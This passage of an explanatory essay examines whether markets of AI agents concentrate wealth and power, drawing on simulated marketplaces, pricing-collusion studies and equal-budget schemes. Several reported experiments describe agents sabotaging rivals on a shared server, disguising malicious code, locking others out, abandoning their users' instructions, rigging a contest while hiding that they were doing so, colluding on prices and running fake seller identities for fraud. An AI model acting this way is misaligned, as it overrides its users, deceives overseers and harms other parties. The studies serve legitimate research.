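Collison also assumes that personal agents will act in the consumer's interest, which is hard for a user to check. Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026) point out in *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* that a shopper who gets a shortlist from an agent can't see which products the agent left out, or whether a seller paid for a place on the list.

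Shops may also try to keep agents out. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser that can shop on Amazon for its users, and a federal judge blocked the browser from the store. An appeals court lifted that order in August 2026, but the case continues.

Prices that vary from person to person are another obstacle. Candelon and colleagues describe how, in December 2025, two consumer groups asked 437 volunteers to buy the same groceries through the delivery service Instacart. At one shop in Washington, the price of a dozen eggs ranged from $3.99 to $4.79 depending on the buyer, a difference of 20%. Instacart described the price tests as limited and random, and ended them soon afterwards. An agent that saw only its own user's price couldn't have detected the difference, however strong its model, but even weak agents could have found it by comparing prices.

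## Do reputation, speed, copying and ownership widen early leads?

An agent can stay ahead of equally strong rivals if each success makes the next one more likely. For example, a designer with ten good reviews will find work more easily than an equally good designer with none. Social scientists call this cumulative advantage. A lead improves an agent's chances of success, and each success adds to the lead. If success didn't add to the lead, the agent would stay in front but wouldn't pull further ahead.

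How far the leader pulls away depends on how strongly past success counts. Suppose two equally good agents have completed one job each, and each agent's chance of getting the next job is proportional to the number it has completed. The agent that gets the next job has a 2/3 chance of getting the one after it, and if it gets that one too, its chance rises to 3/4. Each agent's share of the jobs still settles over time, as shares do under proof of stake with constant rewards, and the other agent is certain to get more work eventually.

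If the chances depend on the square of past jobs instead, the early winner's odds rise to 4/5 and then 9/10, and the other agent has about a 54% chance of never working again. In the yard-sale model, chance alone is enough to leave one owner, even without such an advantage for the leader.

### How reputation decides who gets a job

Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, built AI-Work, a simulated marketplace for freelance agents. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains to get better at one type of task. Nobody can see how skilled an agent is, but everyone can see its reputation for each type of task. The platform gives each bid a score:

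score = reputation^0.6 × (client's budget / price)^0.4.

It adds a little randomness, then offers each job to the highest-scoring bidder. An agent with more offers than it can handle keeps the ones it prefers, and the rest go to the next bidder.

Reputation is an average of past job scores, weighted towards recent ones and pulled towards a community average. Suppose the community average is 0.5, which is also where a newcomer starts, and that the newcomer and an established rival both do work worth 0.8. Under AI-Work's default settings, the rival's reputation settles at 0.70. If the rival asks for $10, the newcomer has to ask for about $6 for its bid to score as well. But one good job lifts the newcomer's reputation to 0.65, and it can then ask for almost $9.

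The loop in AI-Work is limited because reputation measures how good an agent's work is, so the hundredth good job adds almost nothing to it. Agents sometimes become more skilled by working, but skill has a maximum too. AI-Work also helps agents whose bids fail. The platform tests them on the task they most wanted and publishes the result, so they can build a reputation without being hired.

The first job would be more valuable in a market without such tests. Chiu and colleagues cite Pallais's research on human freelancers, which found that even small early gains in reputation could have a significant long-term effect.

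### Taking many jobs at once

A popular human freelancer soon runs out of hours and has to turn work away, which leaves jobs for others. A software agent can run several copies of itself and accept everything it is offered. Suppose eight agents bid for eight identical jobs, and every client ranks the agents in the same order:

| Jobs each agent can take | Agents that get work | Gini coefficient of jobs |
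|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.875 |

An agent that is only slightly better than the next can get all the work if it has enough capacity. This effect is weaker when jobs vary and agents have a separate reputation for each type. If the eight jobs include two of each of four types, and a different agent leads in each type, four agents get two jobs each, even if each could take more.

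Chiu and colleagues found this pattern in a simulated market of 100 agents. The Gini coefficient, averaged over 20 runs, was 0.70 with one type of job and 0.24 with 64. Because the agents acted at random, the difference reflects the structure of the market rather than bidding skill. In a separate test, raising each agent's capacity from one job to eight increased concentration sharply when there were few types of job, and much less when there were many.

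Language-model agents showed a weaker version of the same effect. With 64 agents, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.66 with four types of job to 0.57 with 16. Part of that inequality came from strategy, because the half of the agents whose prompt helped them assess their rivals and plan earned more.

The Gini coefficient also rose with the number of agents, from 0.50 with 8 agents to 0.55 with 32 and 0.66 with 64, with four types of job in each case. The maximum possible Gini coefficient is lower in a small group, which accounts for the increase from 8 to 32 agents, since both figures are about 57% of their maximum. The increase from 32 to 64 is larger than this can explain, but each figure is an average of only five runs. Chiu and colleagues attribute the rise to having fewer jobs per agent, although they also say they kept that ratio about constant.

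### How language models shared the market

In another experiment, eight language models competed with two simple programs for 100 rounds. Each agent could take up to three of the 16 jobs in a round. The table shows averages over ten runs, with each agent's reputation in its best type of task.

| Agent | Market share | Winning price, as a share of the client's budget | Best reputation (out of 5) |
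|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.0% | 55% | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 74% | 4.4 |
| GLM-4.5 | 13.0% | 78% | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.7% | 87% | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 73% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 9.9% | 79% | 4.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 9.6% | 76% | 4.6 |
| Program that specialises | 7.1% | 91% | 4.4 |
| Program that chases the biggest budgets | 5.2% | 80% | 3.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.7% | 86% | 3.9 |

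No model came close to taking over the market. GPT-OSS-120B led by undercutting everyone and won 93% of the jobs it tried for. Reputation mattered most among the lowest-ranked agents. The two with the smallest shares were the only ones without a strong reputation in any type of task.

Single runs were probably more unequal than these averages. GPT-5's margin of error was 5.8 percentage points, which implies that its share in a single run typically differed from its average by about nine points. Early luck that grew into larger leads could explain this variation, but so could other kinds of randomness.

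Some evidence also suggests that early leads don't become permanent. In a field of ten, every language model except Llama finished about four to six places above its worst rank. These models are all outdated now, so their final order matters less than how much the rankings could change within a run.

### Copies that start without a reputation

Wealth doesn't always become more unequal when some agents win more work. In *When Agent Markets Arrive*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built Diagon, a market in which 25 language-model agents hire one another. Each round, every agent receives two tasks that it must pay others to do, and it bids for other agents' tasks.

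The Gini coefficient of contracts was 0.39 with the market, compared with 0.28 when agents did all their own tasks. But wealth was more equal with the market, with a Gini coefficient of 0.33 instead of 0.42. One likely reason is that an agent that wins few contracts still has its own tasks to hand out. Trade wasn't the only difference, however, because the self-sufficient agents also had no reputations and were paid according to a test instead of a buyer's judgement.

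Agents with better reputations tended to end up richer. The correlation was 0.44, so reputation statistically accounts for about a fifth of the variation in wealth, but skill may partly explain both. Wealth rankings also changed over time. About a third of the agents in the poorest quarter after round 6 had left it by round 24.

Every six rounds, Diagon also removed the poorest agent and added a copy of the richest. The copy kept the original's model and skills but had to earn its own reputation. Because Liu and colleagues wrote this rule, the copying doesn't show that markets lead successful agents to multiply. The rule also had little time to change the population, since 24 rounds allow at most four replacements among 25 agents.

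Copying helps an agent more when the copies can share a name. An AI-Work agent that takes eight jobs at once uses the same reputation to win all eight, while a new Diagon copy has to persuade clients without an existing reputation. Copies under different names can still get around equal shares by posing as separate participants (Sybil identities).

### Answering first

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) found in *Magentic Marketplace* that agents can win customers simply by replying quickly. In this simulated market, built mainly at Microsoft, customers' agents look for a restaurant or a contractor, and businesses' agents reply with offers. Customers' agents chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and almost never chose the third.

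Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave a business a 10 to 30 times advantage. The advantage was smallest, at 4.5 times, when GPT-4.1 was choosing a contractor and took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. The order of businesses in the search results hardly affected the leading models' choices, so the advantage came from when an offer arrived.

Choosing the first offer does no harm if all the offers are equally good. But when the search results grew from three businesses to a hundred, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect this was partly because unsuitable businesses sometimes replied first.

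Speed makes one business dominant only if the same business is usually the fastest. Suppose three equally good restaurants compete for 100 customers a day, and the first to reply gets 80, the next 15 and the last 5. If the order is random each day, each restaurant averages about 33 customers, but if one has faster software and always replies first, it gets 80 every day.

This would become a loop only if the extra sales paid for more speed. Bansal and colleagues warn of an arms race to respond faster, but the businesses in their market didn't learn or invest. Their experiment therefore shows that faster businesses win sales, but not whether they would use the revenue to get faster. Even if they did, a business that already answers first would gain nothing by answering sooner, unless a rival was catching up.

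### When every buyer picks the same seller

A market can also look dominated by one seller when no seller's lead is growing. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studied expert services, such as car repair, where the seller knows what the buyer needs and the buyer can't check. In each market, four sellers and four buyers, all running GPT-5.1, traded for 16 rounds.

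Sellers with at least one customer served an average of 2.5 to 4.0 customers per round, depending on the rules and the sellers' instructions. In earlier experiments with people, the average was 1.5 to 1.6. An average of 4.0 means all four buyers went to a single seller in every round.

The buyers mostly looked for low prices. Four copies of one model that see the same four prices will probably make the same choice, while people's choices vary more. Reputation doesn't seem to have caused the concentration. In half the conditions, the sellers' labels changed every round, so buyers couldn't recognise a seller they had used before. When buyers could recognise sellers, concentration was lower in seven of eight comparisons.

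These averages describe customers within a round, so they can't show whether the same seller kept winning. If the four sellers took turns having the lowest price, each could serve all four buyers in four of the 16 rounds. The average would be 4.0, the highest possible, but every seller would have served 16 customers in total.

Having many customers didn't necessarily make a seller rich either. When Erlei and Meub told sellers to maximise the combined payoff of seller and buyer, and buyers couldn't identify sellers or verify their work, active sellers had 3.5 customers each but lost money on average because their prices were too low to cover their costs.

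### A tourism boom that didn't reach the workers

Ownership could create a more lasting loop, because owners can use profits to buy more businesses, which then earn more profits. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) tested part of this loop in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* by putting 100 language-model agents in a simulation of Lakeside, a tourist district of Pokhara in Nepal. The agents worked shifts, bought food and could pay one another. Some owned one of the district's 762 businesses and could set its prices and wages.

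The researchers ran the town for two simulated weeks at different levels of tourism. The table compares results at the lowest and highest levels, with amounts in Nepalese rupees.

| | Few tourists | Many tourists |
|---|---|---|
| Tourists arriving per hour | 0.5 | 6 |
| Business revenue | 289,370 | 1,337,007 |
| Wages | 260,389 | 267,459 |
| Wages as a share of revenue | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Revenue left after wages | 28,981 | 1,069,548 |
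| Gini coefficient of agents' wealth | 0.671 | 0.671 |

Revenue rose 4.62-fold because 50% more businesses made sales and each took in about three times as much. Wages rose by only 3%, which could easily be chance. Yet wealth inequality among the agents did not increase.

This results mainly from how the simulation counts wealth. The Gini coefficient covers only the agents' own cash and bank balances, but the extra revenue stayed in the businesses' accounts. With many tourists, the revenue left after wages came to about 10,700 rupees per agent, more than two fifths of what the median agent held. If a few owners had been able to withdraw it, inequality would have risen.

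Regmi and colleagues conclude that the gains went to owners instead of workers. Their figures show that workers missed out, but not that any agent became richer by owning a business. There were 762 businesses and only 100 agents, so much of the money may have gone to businesses that no agent owned.

The falling wage share may also have less to do with ownership than with agents rarely adjusting prices or pay. In a real town, a full restaurant might raise its prices and offer higher pay to attract staff. Here, agents changed prices only about 18 times in roughly 28,000 actions per run, and about 0.3% of menu items ever had a new price. The researchers can't tell how much of this came from the agents' reluctance and how much from starting with fixed menus. They suggest that reminding owners they can raise wages might change the result, but they haven't tested this.

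### Why two weeks is too short

The researchers also ran the town for longer with a normal number of tourists. These runs were separate from the tourism boom, so they don't show what happens to inequality after a boom.

| Length of run | Number of runs | Correlation between starting and final wealth ranks | Agents that moved to a different fifth of the wealth ranking | Final Gini coefficient | Share held by the richest tenth |
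|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9 | 0.96 | 21% | 0.672 | 58% |
| 12 weeks | 4 | 0.83 | 45% | 0.654 | 54% |
| 26 weeks | 1 | 0.75 | 46% | 0.643 | 51% |

In the 26-week run, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.674 to 0.643. It rose slightly in the first two weeks, fell until about week 10 and then levelled off. A two-week run would have shown inequality rising and a wealth ranking that seemed almost fixed.

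Two weeks is too short because the agents started with large savings relative to their pay. The median agent had about 24,000 rupees, but wages averaged about 2,600 per agent over two weeks, so an agent's rank depended mostly on its starting balance. Over 26 weeks, wages at that rate would total about 34,000 rupees, enough to change many agents' ranks. One 26-week run isn't enough to show how far inequality would usually fall, though it also fell in the four 12-week runs.

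Regmi and colleagues also gave 20 of the 100 agents, chosen at random, a head start of 5,000 rupees each and followed them for 13 days. At the end, these agents were still ahead by 96.7% of the grant, so their lead had shrunk slightly rather than grown. They had spent only 3% to 4% of the money, while studies usually find that people spend 20% to 50%.

This is the most direct test in these experiments of whether money leads to more money, and over two weeks it didn't. But the agents may have had no good way to make the grant grow, since the actions the researchers describe include working, buying food and setting prices, but not buying a business. A longer test could also come out differently, for the same reason that the two-week wealth figures were misleading.

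The choice of language model mattered more than the number of tourists. Replacing Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b raised the Gini coefficient by 5.8%, to about 0.71, and cut the median agent's wealth by 23%. That rise in the Gini coefficient is larger than the whole decline over 26 weeks. It may be partly because gpt-oss-20b is less competent, as it failed at economic actions about twice as often. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect, though that test used only six matched pairs of runs for each comparison.

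### Which loops the evidence shows

Several experiments show that a lead brings more success, but few show that success then extends the lead:

| Source of the lead | Does it bring more success? | Does success extend the lead? |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Yes, through AI-Work's scoring rule | Yes, up to a ceiling |
| Taking many jobs at once | Yes, especially with few types of job | Not tested, since capacity was fixed |
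| Answering first | Yes, with 2025 models | Only argued |
| Copying the richest agent | Not measured separately | Only because Diagon's rules required it |
| Owning a business | Revenue grew much faster than wages | Not tested |

Reputation is the only complete feedback loop here, and the simulation's rules partly create it. Chiu and colleagues argue that it could become much stronger outside their simulation. If one agent has a far better reputation and can be copied cheaply, clients may stop trying anyone else, so its rivals never get the work that would help them improve. They compare this with software, where a few companies often dominate because an extra copy costs almost nothing to make.

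These advantages could also reinforce one another. An agent with a good reputation could use its profits to run more copies, answer faster and buy businesses, each of which could bring in more profit. There is no report of an agent doing this in these experiments, so the idea that several small leads combine into a permanent one is plausible but untested.

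## When does wealth become power over the other agents?

If power is the ability to change what other agents can get, a rich agent has power over another only if the other can't easily do without the rich agent. Suppose one agent owns all the processor-hours on a cluster, and a second agent needs ten of them for a job worth $50. If a cloud provider also sells hours at $1 each, the second agent can keep $40 whatever the owner does. If nobody else sells hours, the same holdings give the owner power over the second agent, because the owner can refuse to sell, or charge almost $5 an hour and take nearly all of the $50.

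Besides using force, a rich agent might gain power by having better alternatives to a deal, controlling something everyone needs, colluding on prices, using false identities or influencing the rules. Most experiments on these routes measured prices or fraud over a fixed number of rounds. They didn't test whether a rich agent could buy control and keep it, so the claim that wealth leads to lasting power rests mainly on argument.

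### Better outside options

Suppose two agents can earn $100 by working together, or $10 each on their own. If they split the extra $80 equally, each gets $50. Now suppose one of them is rich enough to pursue another project that would earn it $60 instead. Working together now adds only $30, so splitting that equally gives the rich agent $75 and the poor one $25.

The rich agent might also pay to make the poor agent's alternatives worse. If it signed exclusive contracts with everyone else who might hire the poor agent, the poor agent would have no other offers, and the rich agent's share would rise to $80. This is worth doing if the contracts cost less than $5. But if even one rival hadn't signed and offered the poor agent $40, the rich agent would have to match the offer.

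Language-model agents don't always use this advantage, as the small discounts of the richest buyers in Zhu and colleagues' haggling experiment suggest.

### Control of something everyone needs

An agent that controls a shared resource has power over the others if they need its permission to use the resource and can't replace it. The agent doesn't need money for this. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of Claude each had to rewrite the same program in a different language on a server they all shared. At first, none of them knew about the others.

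The agents soon assumed someone was obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that kept killing rival processes, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. In many runs, one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out.

Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model, and the outcome depended on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In some runs with Mythos models, one agent locked the others out and later let them back in as part of a truce, so an agent that can lock others out won't necessarily keep them out. Wealth played no part in these episodes, but it would matter if an agent could buy administrator rights or the server itself.

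Under proof of stake, wealth brings control, because an investor's chance of being picked to update the ledger is proportional to the coins it holds. Suppose an investor with a share s of the coins leaves out a rival's payment from every update it makes. The payment then goes through after an average of 1/(1 − s) updates, which is 2 if the investor owns half the coins and 10 if it owns 90%. In some designs, a large enough holder can also reject other investors' updates and shut the rival out completely.

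Even agents without special access can interfere with one another. When Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity, they flooded it with programs that checked it 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117.

Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave each user a separate agent and had the agents share a resource, such as a compute budget. Some agents overrode other users' requests. In all four environments tested, the group did worse than a single agent serving everyone. When agents shared a budget, naming a team leader and stating priorities improved the results, so giving one agent more authority isn't always harmful.

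A platform that connects buyers and sellers also controls something both need. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, cite work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that together exploited the biases of shopping agents. The shoppers lost out even though the platforms and sellers had made no agreement.

### Pricing programs that learned to charge more

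Sellers that are each too weak to control a market can still have power over buyers if they all keep prices high. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the classic experiment on software that does this. In the basic version, two programs sold competing goods and set their prices at the same time in each round, with no way to communicate.

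Each program used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. It saw both prices from the previous round and kept a score for each of 15 possible prices in each of the 225 situations this created. After every round, it updated the score of the price it had just used:

new score = 0.85 × old score + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best score available next round).

The programs tried prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the ones with the highest scores. They consistently learned to charge more than competing sellers would.

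Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs. Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price was about 1.47, and a monopolist would have charged about 1.93. The programs charged 1.78 on average, about two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Under the model's demand formula, each seller makes 44% more profit at that price than at the competitive one, and the share of customers who buy nothing rises from 6% to 17%.

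Calvano and colleagues argued that the threat of punishment kept the programs' prices high. When they forced one program to cut its price for a single round, the other cut its own, and both then returned to high prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso saw the same pattern, but they also saw it in 960 of the 1,024 pairs after forcing a price increase. That response to an increase is hard to explain as a way to deter undercutting.

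Undercutting also remained profitable despite the threat. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated each program's best response to its partner and found that playing it would have raised the program's profits by 17.5% on average. The programs kept prices high because they had never learned this better strategy.

The programs' power over buyers also depended on staying with the same partner. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped the programs from learning and matched ones from different pairs, average prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way to the monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues also matched programs from different pairs but let them keep learning. The extra profit from high prices fell from 85% of the maximum to about 20%, then partly recovered.

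*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites the argument that high prices harm consumers whatever strategy produced them. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* describes other learning programs that charged high prices although they remembered too little to threaten anyone. But the cause of high prices affects how long the sellers' power lasts, since a cheaper rival or a software update could end prices that aren't backed by threats.

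### From simulations to real prices

Calvano's programs needed about a million rounds to settle, which would take 114 years if sellers changed prices once an hour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) weakens the objection that this is too slow to matter in practice by showing that more advanced algorithms learn to collude much faster in some runs.

Other results suggest that collusion is fragile. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reviews work in which programs didn't collude if they kept trying enough random prices, and collusion broke down when programs moved from training to a market. In a simulation by Hettich, summarised in *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), profits fell quickly as more firms joined, but were still slightly above the competitive level with ten firms.

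There is also some evidence from real markets. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites a study which found that pricing software raised profit margins only at gas stations with a local rival. If the software had simply been better at judging demand, stations without a rival should have gained too, so it probably weakened competition. According to the paper, keeping prices high without communicating is generally lawful. US courts have dealt with cases where sellers did communicate, such as the poster sellers on Amazon who agreed on prices and then wrote software to carry out the agreement.

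### Language models that divide a market

Firms can also collude by staying out of each other's markets. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, studied this in Cournot competition, where firms choose how much to make and the price depends on the total. Two language-model agents each ran a firm that could make two goods, and they couldn't send each other messages. The price of each good was 100 minus half the total quantity of that good. One firm could make the first good for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm had the opposite costs.

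In all ten runs with these costs, each firm came to dominate the good it could make more cheaply, often making about 80 units while its rival made about 5. The table compares this with two benchmarks.

| | Output of the cheaper producer | Output of its rival | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm responds independently | 47 | 27 | 63.3 | 1,444 |
| Each firm acts as a monopolist in one good | 60 | 0 | 70.0 | 1,800 |
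| Typical division by the agents | 80 | 5 | 57.5 | 1,438 |

The agents divided the market but produced too much to profit from doing so. At their typical quantities, buyers paid less and the firms earned slightly less than under independent competition. Market concentration can therefore be a poor measure of power over buyers.

Agents that can talk to each other also collude explicitly. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product at the same wholesale cost, and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had agreed on minimum prices.

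Without the channel, the agents used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching prices alone are weak evidence of it, because competing sellers with equal costs would charge the same price. Anthropic doesn't report how far these prices were above cost.

The chatting agents in *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* went further by enforcing minimum prices and taking turns at the profitable trades, though nobody had suggested either. The write-up gives a high "illegality score" to 75% of games with Grok 4 and 32% with Claude Sonnet 4, both 2025 models. But in *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that agents on a team often planned to collude without acting on the plan.

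### A ban compared with fines

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used a version of Lin's market to test whether rules could stop firms from dividing it up. They ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and pairs of these models. They called a division severe if concentration or specialisation was far above the level expected from independent firms.

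| Condition | Severe division | Strong or severe division |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| Written ban in the agents' instructions | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Published rules with automatic penalties | 5.6% | 24.4% |

The written ban made little difference, and firms run by GPT-5 Mini divided the market more under it. In the condition with penalties, a program checked the firms' output each round. It first issued a warning, then took 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, and could finally suspend the firm. Firms could earn back good standing.

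A firm that cares only about profit will stop colluding if

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ extra profit from colluding.

In the table of Lin's market, each firm earns 356 more per round when the firms divide the market perfectly than when they compete independently. If the program catches them half the time, the penalty has to be at least 711 to cancel that gain on average. The lowest fine, 35% of 1,800, is 630, which is too small, but the next one, 1,350, is large enough.

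The firms didn't always obey the rules they had read. The program issued 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. Total profit was 16% lower than without rules, partly because of the fines. The program checked for the same signs of concentration and specialisation that the researchers used to judge success, so firms might learn to avoid those signs and still charge high prices. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds invite this kind of gaming.

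### One seller with many names

An agent can gain influence through false identities if new names are easy to create and others trust them. Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) tested this in *Agent Bazaar*, using a used-car market with 12 sellers and 12 buyers, all language-model agents. One dishonest agent ran three, six or nine of the sellers. It advertised cars worth about $5,000 as much better ones. A buyer who paid $42,500, the lowest normal price for a mint car, would lose about $37,500.

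Each identity started with an approval rating of 80%. When the rating fell below 30%, the dishonest agent switched to a new identity.

With three identities, it took less than 5% of all revenue. With nine, which made up three quarters of the sellers, it took 10% to 17%, depending on the buyers' model. Buyers also became more cautious, and their bids fell from about ten per round to six. Part of this fall may be because only three honest sellers were left.

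This experiment measured fraud rather than control over other agents, since the dishonest agent couldn't decide who else could trade. False identities would give an agent more direct power in a system where every participant has a vote, because an agent with nine of the 12 names would win every majority decision.

### Influence over the rules

Giving one vote to each coin instead of each name prevents that trick, but it turns wealth directly into power. Suppose three agents hold 49, 49 and 2 coins, and a proposal needs more than half of the coins to pass. Any two agents can pass it, so the agent with 2 coins has as much voting power as either of the others. If one of the large holders buys just 2 coins from the other, it has 51 and wins every vote alone.

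An agent can also influence the rules by proposing them. In several runs of Anthropic's shared-server experiment, agents using Mythos 5 agreed to settle the conflict with a performance contest between their programming languages. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself in its reasoning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents handed over the program and abandoned their users' instructions.

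This worked because the others accepted the contest as fair and kept their word. The Rust agent had no more money than they did. A rich agent might get the same advantage by paying for the tests or for the people who write the rules, but these experiments didn't include that option.

### Rivals and coalitions

A firm keeps its power over prices only if rivals stay out of the market. Karten and colleagues also ran a market in which five firms sold the same product for up to 365 days. Each unit cost the firms $1, and firms that ran out of money could not return. When each customer compared three firms, 87% of the firms using Gemini 3 Flash undercut one another into bankruptcy, and prices ended at 3.4 times cost. With GPT 5.4, 67% went bankrupt and prices reached 3.7 times cost. No firm using Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt, and prices were 1.9 times cost.

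The survivors' power depended on a rule barring new firms. With prices at $3.42, a newcomer that charged $3 and sold ten units a day would make $18 a day after its $2 overhead, before the simulation's tax on cash. A survivor could respond by selling at cost until the newcomer gave up, and a newcomer that expected this might never enter.

Savings help a firm survive such a price war, but only a little in this simulation. A firm that sold nothing would lose 5% of its cash each day plus the overhead, so it would last about 51 days if it started with $500 and 64 days if it started with $1,000. All five firms started with the same cash, so the experiment doesn't show whether the richest firm would usually win.

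Weaker agents can also act together. Suppose a dominant agent has 40 units of computing power and three others have 20 each. Together, the three have 60 and can outbid it or refuse its terms. But if the dominant agent pays one of them to change sides, those two have 60 units between them and the remaining two have 40.

A coalition of this kind has the same weakness as a cartel, since each member may gain by leaving it. Anthropic ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which agents do better together if they cooperate but each can gain by betraying the others. The agents could talk to one another. They all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, so they all did worse.

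## Can equal budgets, taxes or special currencies keep shares even?

Designers can give every agent the same budget, tax the rich ones and share out the proceeds, or issue a currency that outside money can't buy. Each method works under some conditions, but most fail if one agent can pose as many agents.

### Equal budgets and envy

Suppose every agent gets 100 tokens that have no use outside the market, and everyone faces the same prices. Each agent could then afford any bundle that another agent bought but chose its own, so it doesn't envy anyone. Economists call this competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. The idea goes back to Duncan Foley's work in 1967 and Hal Varian's *Equity, envy, and efficiency* (1974). By the first welfare theorem, the result is also Pareto efficient.

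The philosopher Ronald Dworkin used the same idea to define an equal share of resources. In his thought experiment, people on a desert island bid for everything on it with equal budgets. *Equality, Ambition and Insurance* describes how the auctioneer keeps dividing the lots until the market clears and nobody wants to run the auction again. The result passes Dworkin's "envy test" if nobody prefers someone else's share to their own. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018) points out that on Dworkin's account nobody can say what an equal share is without a market, although people usually see markets as a source of inequality.

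Exactly equal budgets can fail when goods are indivisible. If two agents have 100 tokens each and both want the same diamond, both can afford it at any price up to 100 tokens and neither can above that. Budish solves this in *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem* (2008) by making the budgets slightly unequal at random.

In Budish's example, two agents share a big diamond, a small diamond, a pretty rock and an ugly rock, and each can take two objects. Suppose the first agent has 101 tokens and the second has 100, and the objects' prices are 101, 99, 1 and 0. The first buys the big diamond and the ugly rock, and the second buys the small diamond and the pretty rock. The second may still envy the first, but only because of the big diamond. If the first had instead picked both its objects before the second picked any, it would have taken both diamonds.

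Even with unequal budgets, supply may not match demand exactly. The mismatch is measured as the square root of the sum of the squared errors for each kind of object. Budish proved that it needn't exceed √(2kM)/2, where M is the number of kinds of object and k is the most objects one agent can take. This limit doesn't grow with the number of agents. For Harvard Business School, where students took 5 of 50 courses, it was about 11 seats out of 4,500. A product called Schedule Scout now uses the method commercially, according to *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)* (2023).

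### Equal budgets don't give equal satisfaction

An agent gets more for its tokens if few others want what it wants. Suppose a cluster has 60 hours on graphics chips and 60 hours on ordinary processors. The film and protein agents each value a graphics hour at 2 and an ordinary hour at 1, while the translation agent values a graphics hour at 1 and an ordinary hour at 2. Each agent would value the whole cluster at 180, so it's reasonable to compare their valuations on one scale.

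If each agent has 100 tokens, the film and protein agents spend theirs on graphics hours and the translation agent buys all the ordinary hours. The prices are 3.33 tokens for a graphics hour and 1.67 for an ordinary one. Nobody envies anybody, but the translation agent gets twice as much value as the others:

| | Equal budgets (100 each) | Adjusted budgets (120, 120 and 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Film agent | 30 graphics hours, worth 60 | 30 graphics and 12 ordinary hours, worth 72 |
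| Protein agent | 30 graphics hours, worth 60 | 30 graphics and 12 ordinary hours, worth 72 |
| Translation agent | 60 ordinary hours, worth 120 | 36 ordinary hours, worth 72 |
| Total value | 240 | 216 |

The right-hand column applies a remedy from *Fair Division Without Disparate Impact* (Peysakhovich and Kroer, 2019), which proposes that when groups of people have different tastes on average, the group that gets less satisfaction should get larger budgets. The outcome stays Pareto efficient, and nobody envies anyone after allowing for differences in budget. In the example, the total value falls because the translation agent gives up hours that it values more than the others do.

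Peysakhovich and Kroer also considered giving each group the same mix of goods, but this had much bigger drawbacks. Some people received things they didn't want, and they could gain by lying about their values even in a very large market. But with ordinary equal budgets, the most one agent can expect to gain by lying shrinks in proportion as the number of agents grows.

Adjusting budgets requires someone to measure how satisfied each agent is. If the organiser gave larger budgets to agents that said they were less satisfied, every agent would have a reason to exaggerate its dissatisfaction.

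### A token economy for AI agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose using Dworkin's auction for AI agents. Every user would get the same amount of a virtual currency for their agents to bid with, so a user's wealth outside the market wouldn't decide who got what. A user who cared more about one resource could spend more on it and less on others.

The proposal could still lead to inequality. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more out of the same resources. If two users each have 100 tokens and one user's agent wastes 20% of them on badly timed bids, that user in effect has 80. People who have no agent, or don't want one to bid for them, would need some other way to have their preferences counted.

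The proposal is also untested at scale. Tomašev and colleagues recommend small supervised trials, for example on a university's energy grid or a city's delivery vehicles.

The organiser also has to decide how often to issue tokens. If it issues them only once, agents that save more or trade better will end up richer. If it issues 100 every night and unspent tokens expire in the morning, no agent can build up a fortune, but an agent that needs a large block of time once a month can't save up for it.

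### Nozick's objection

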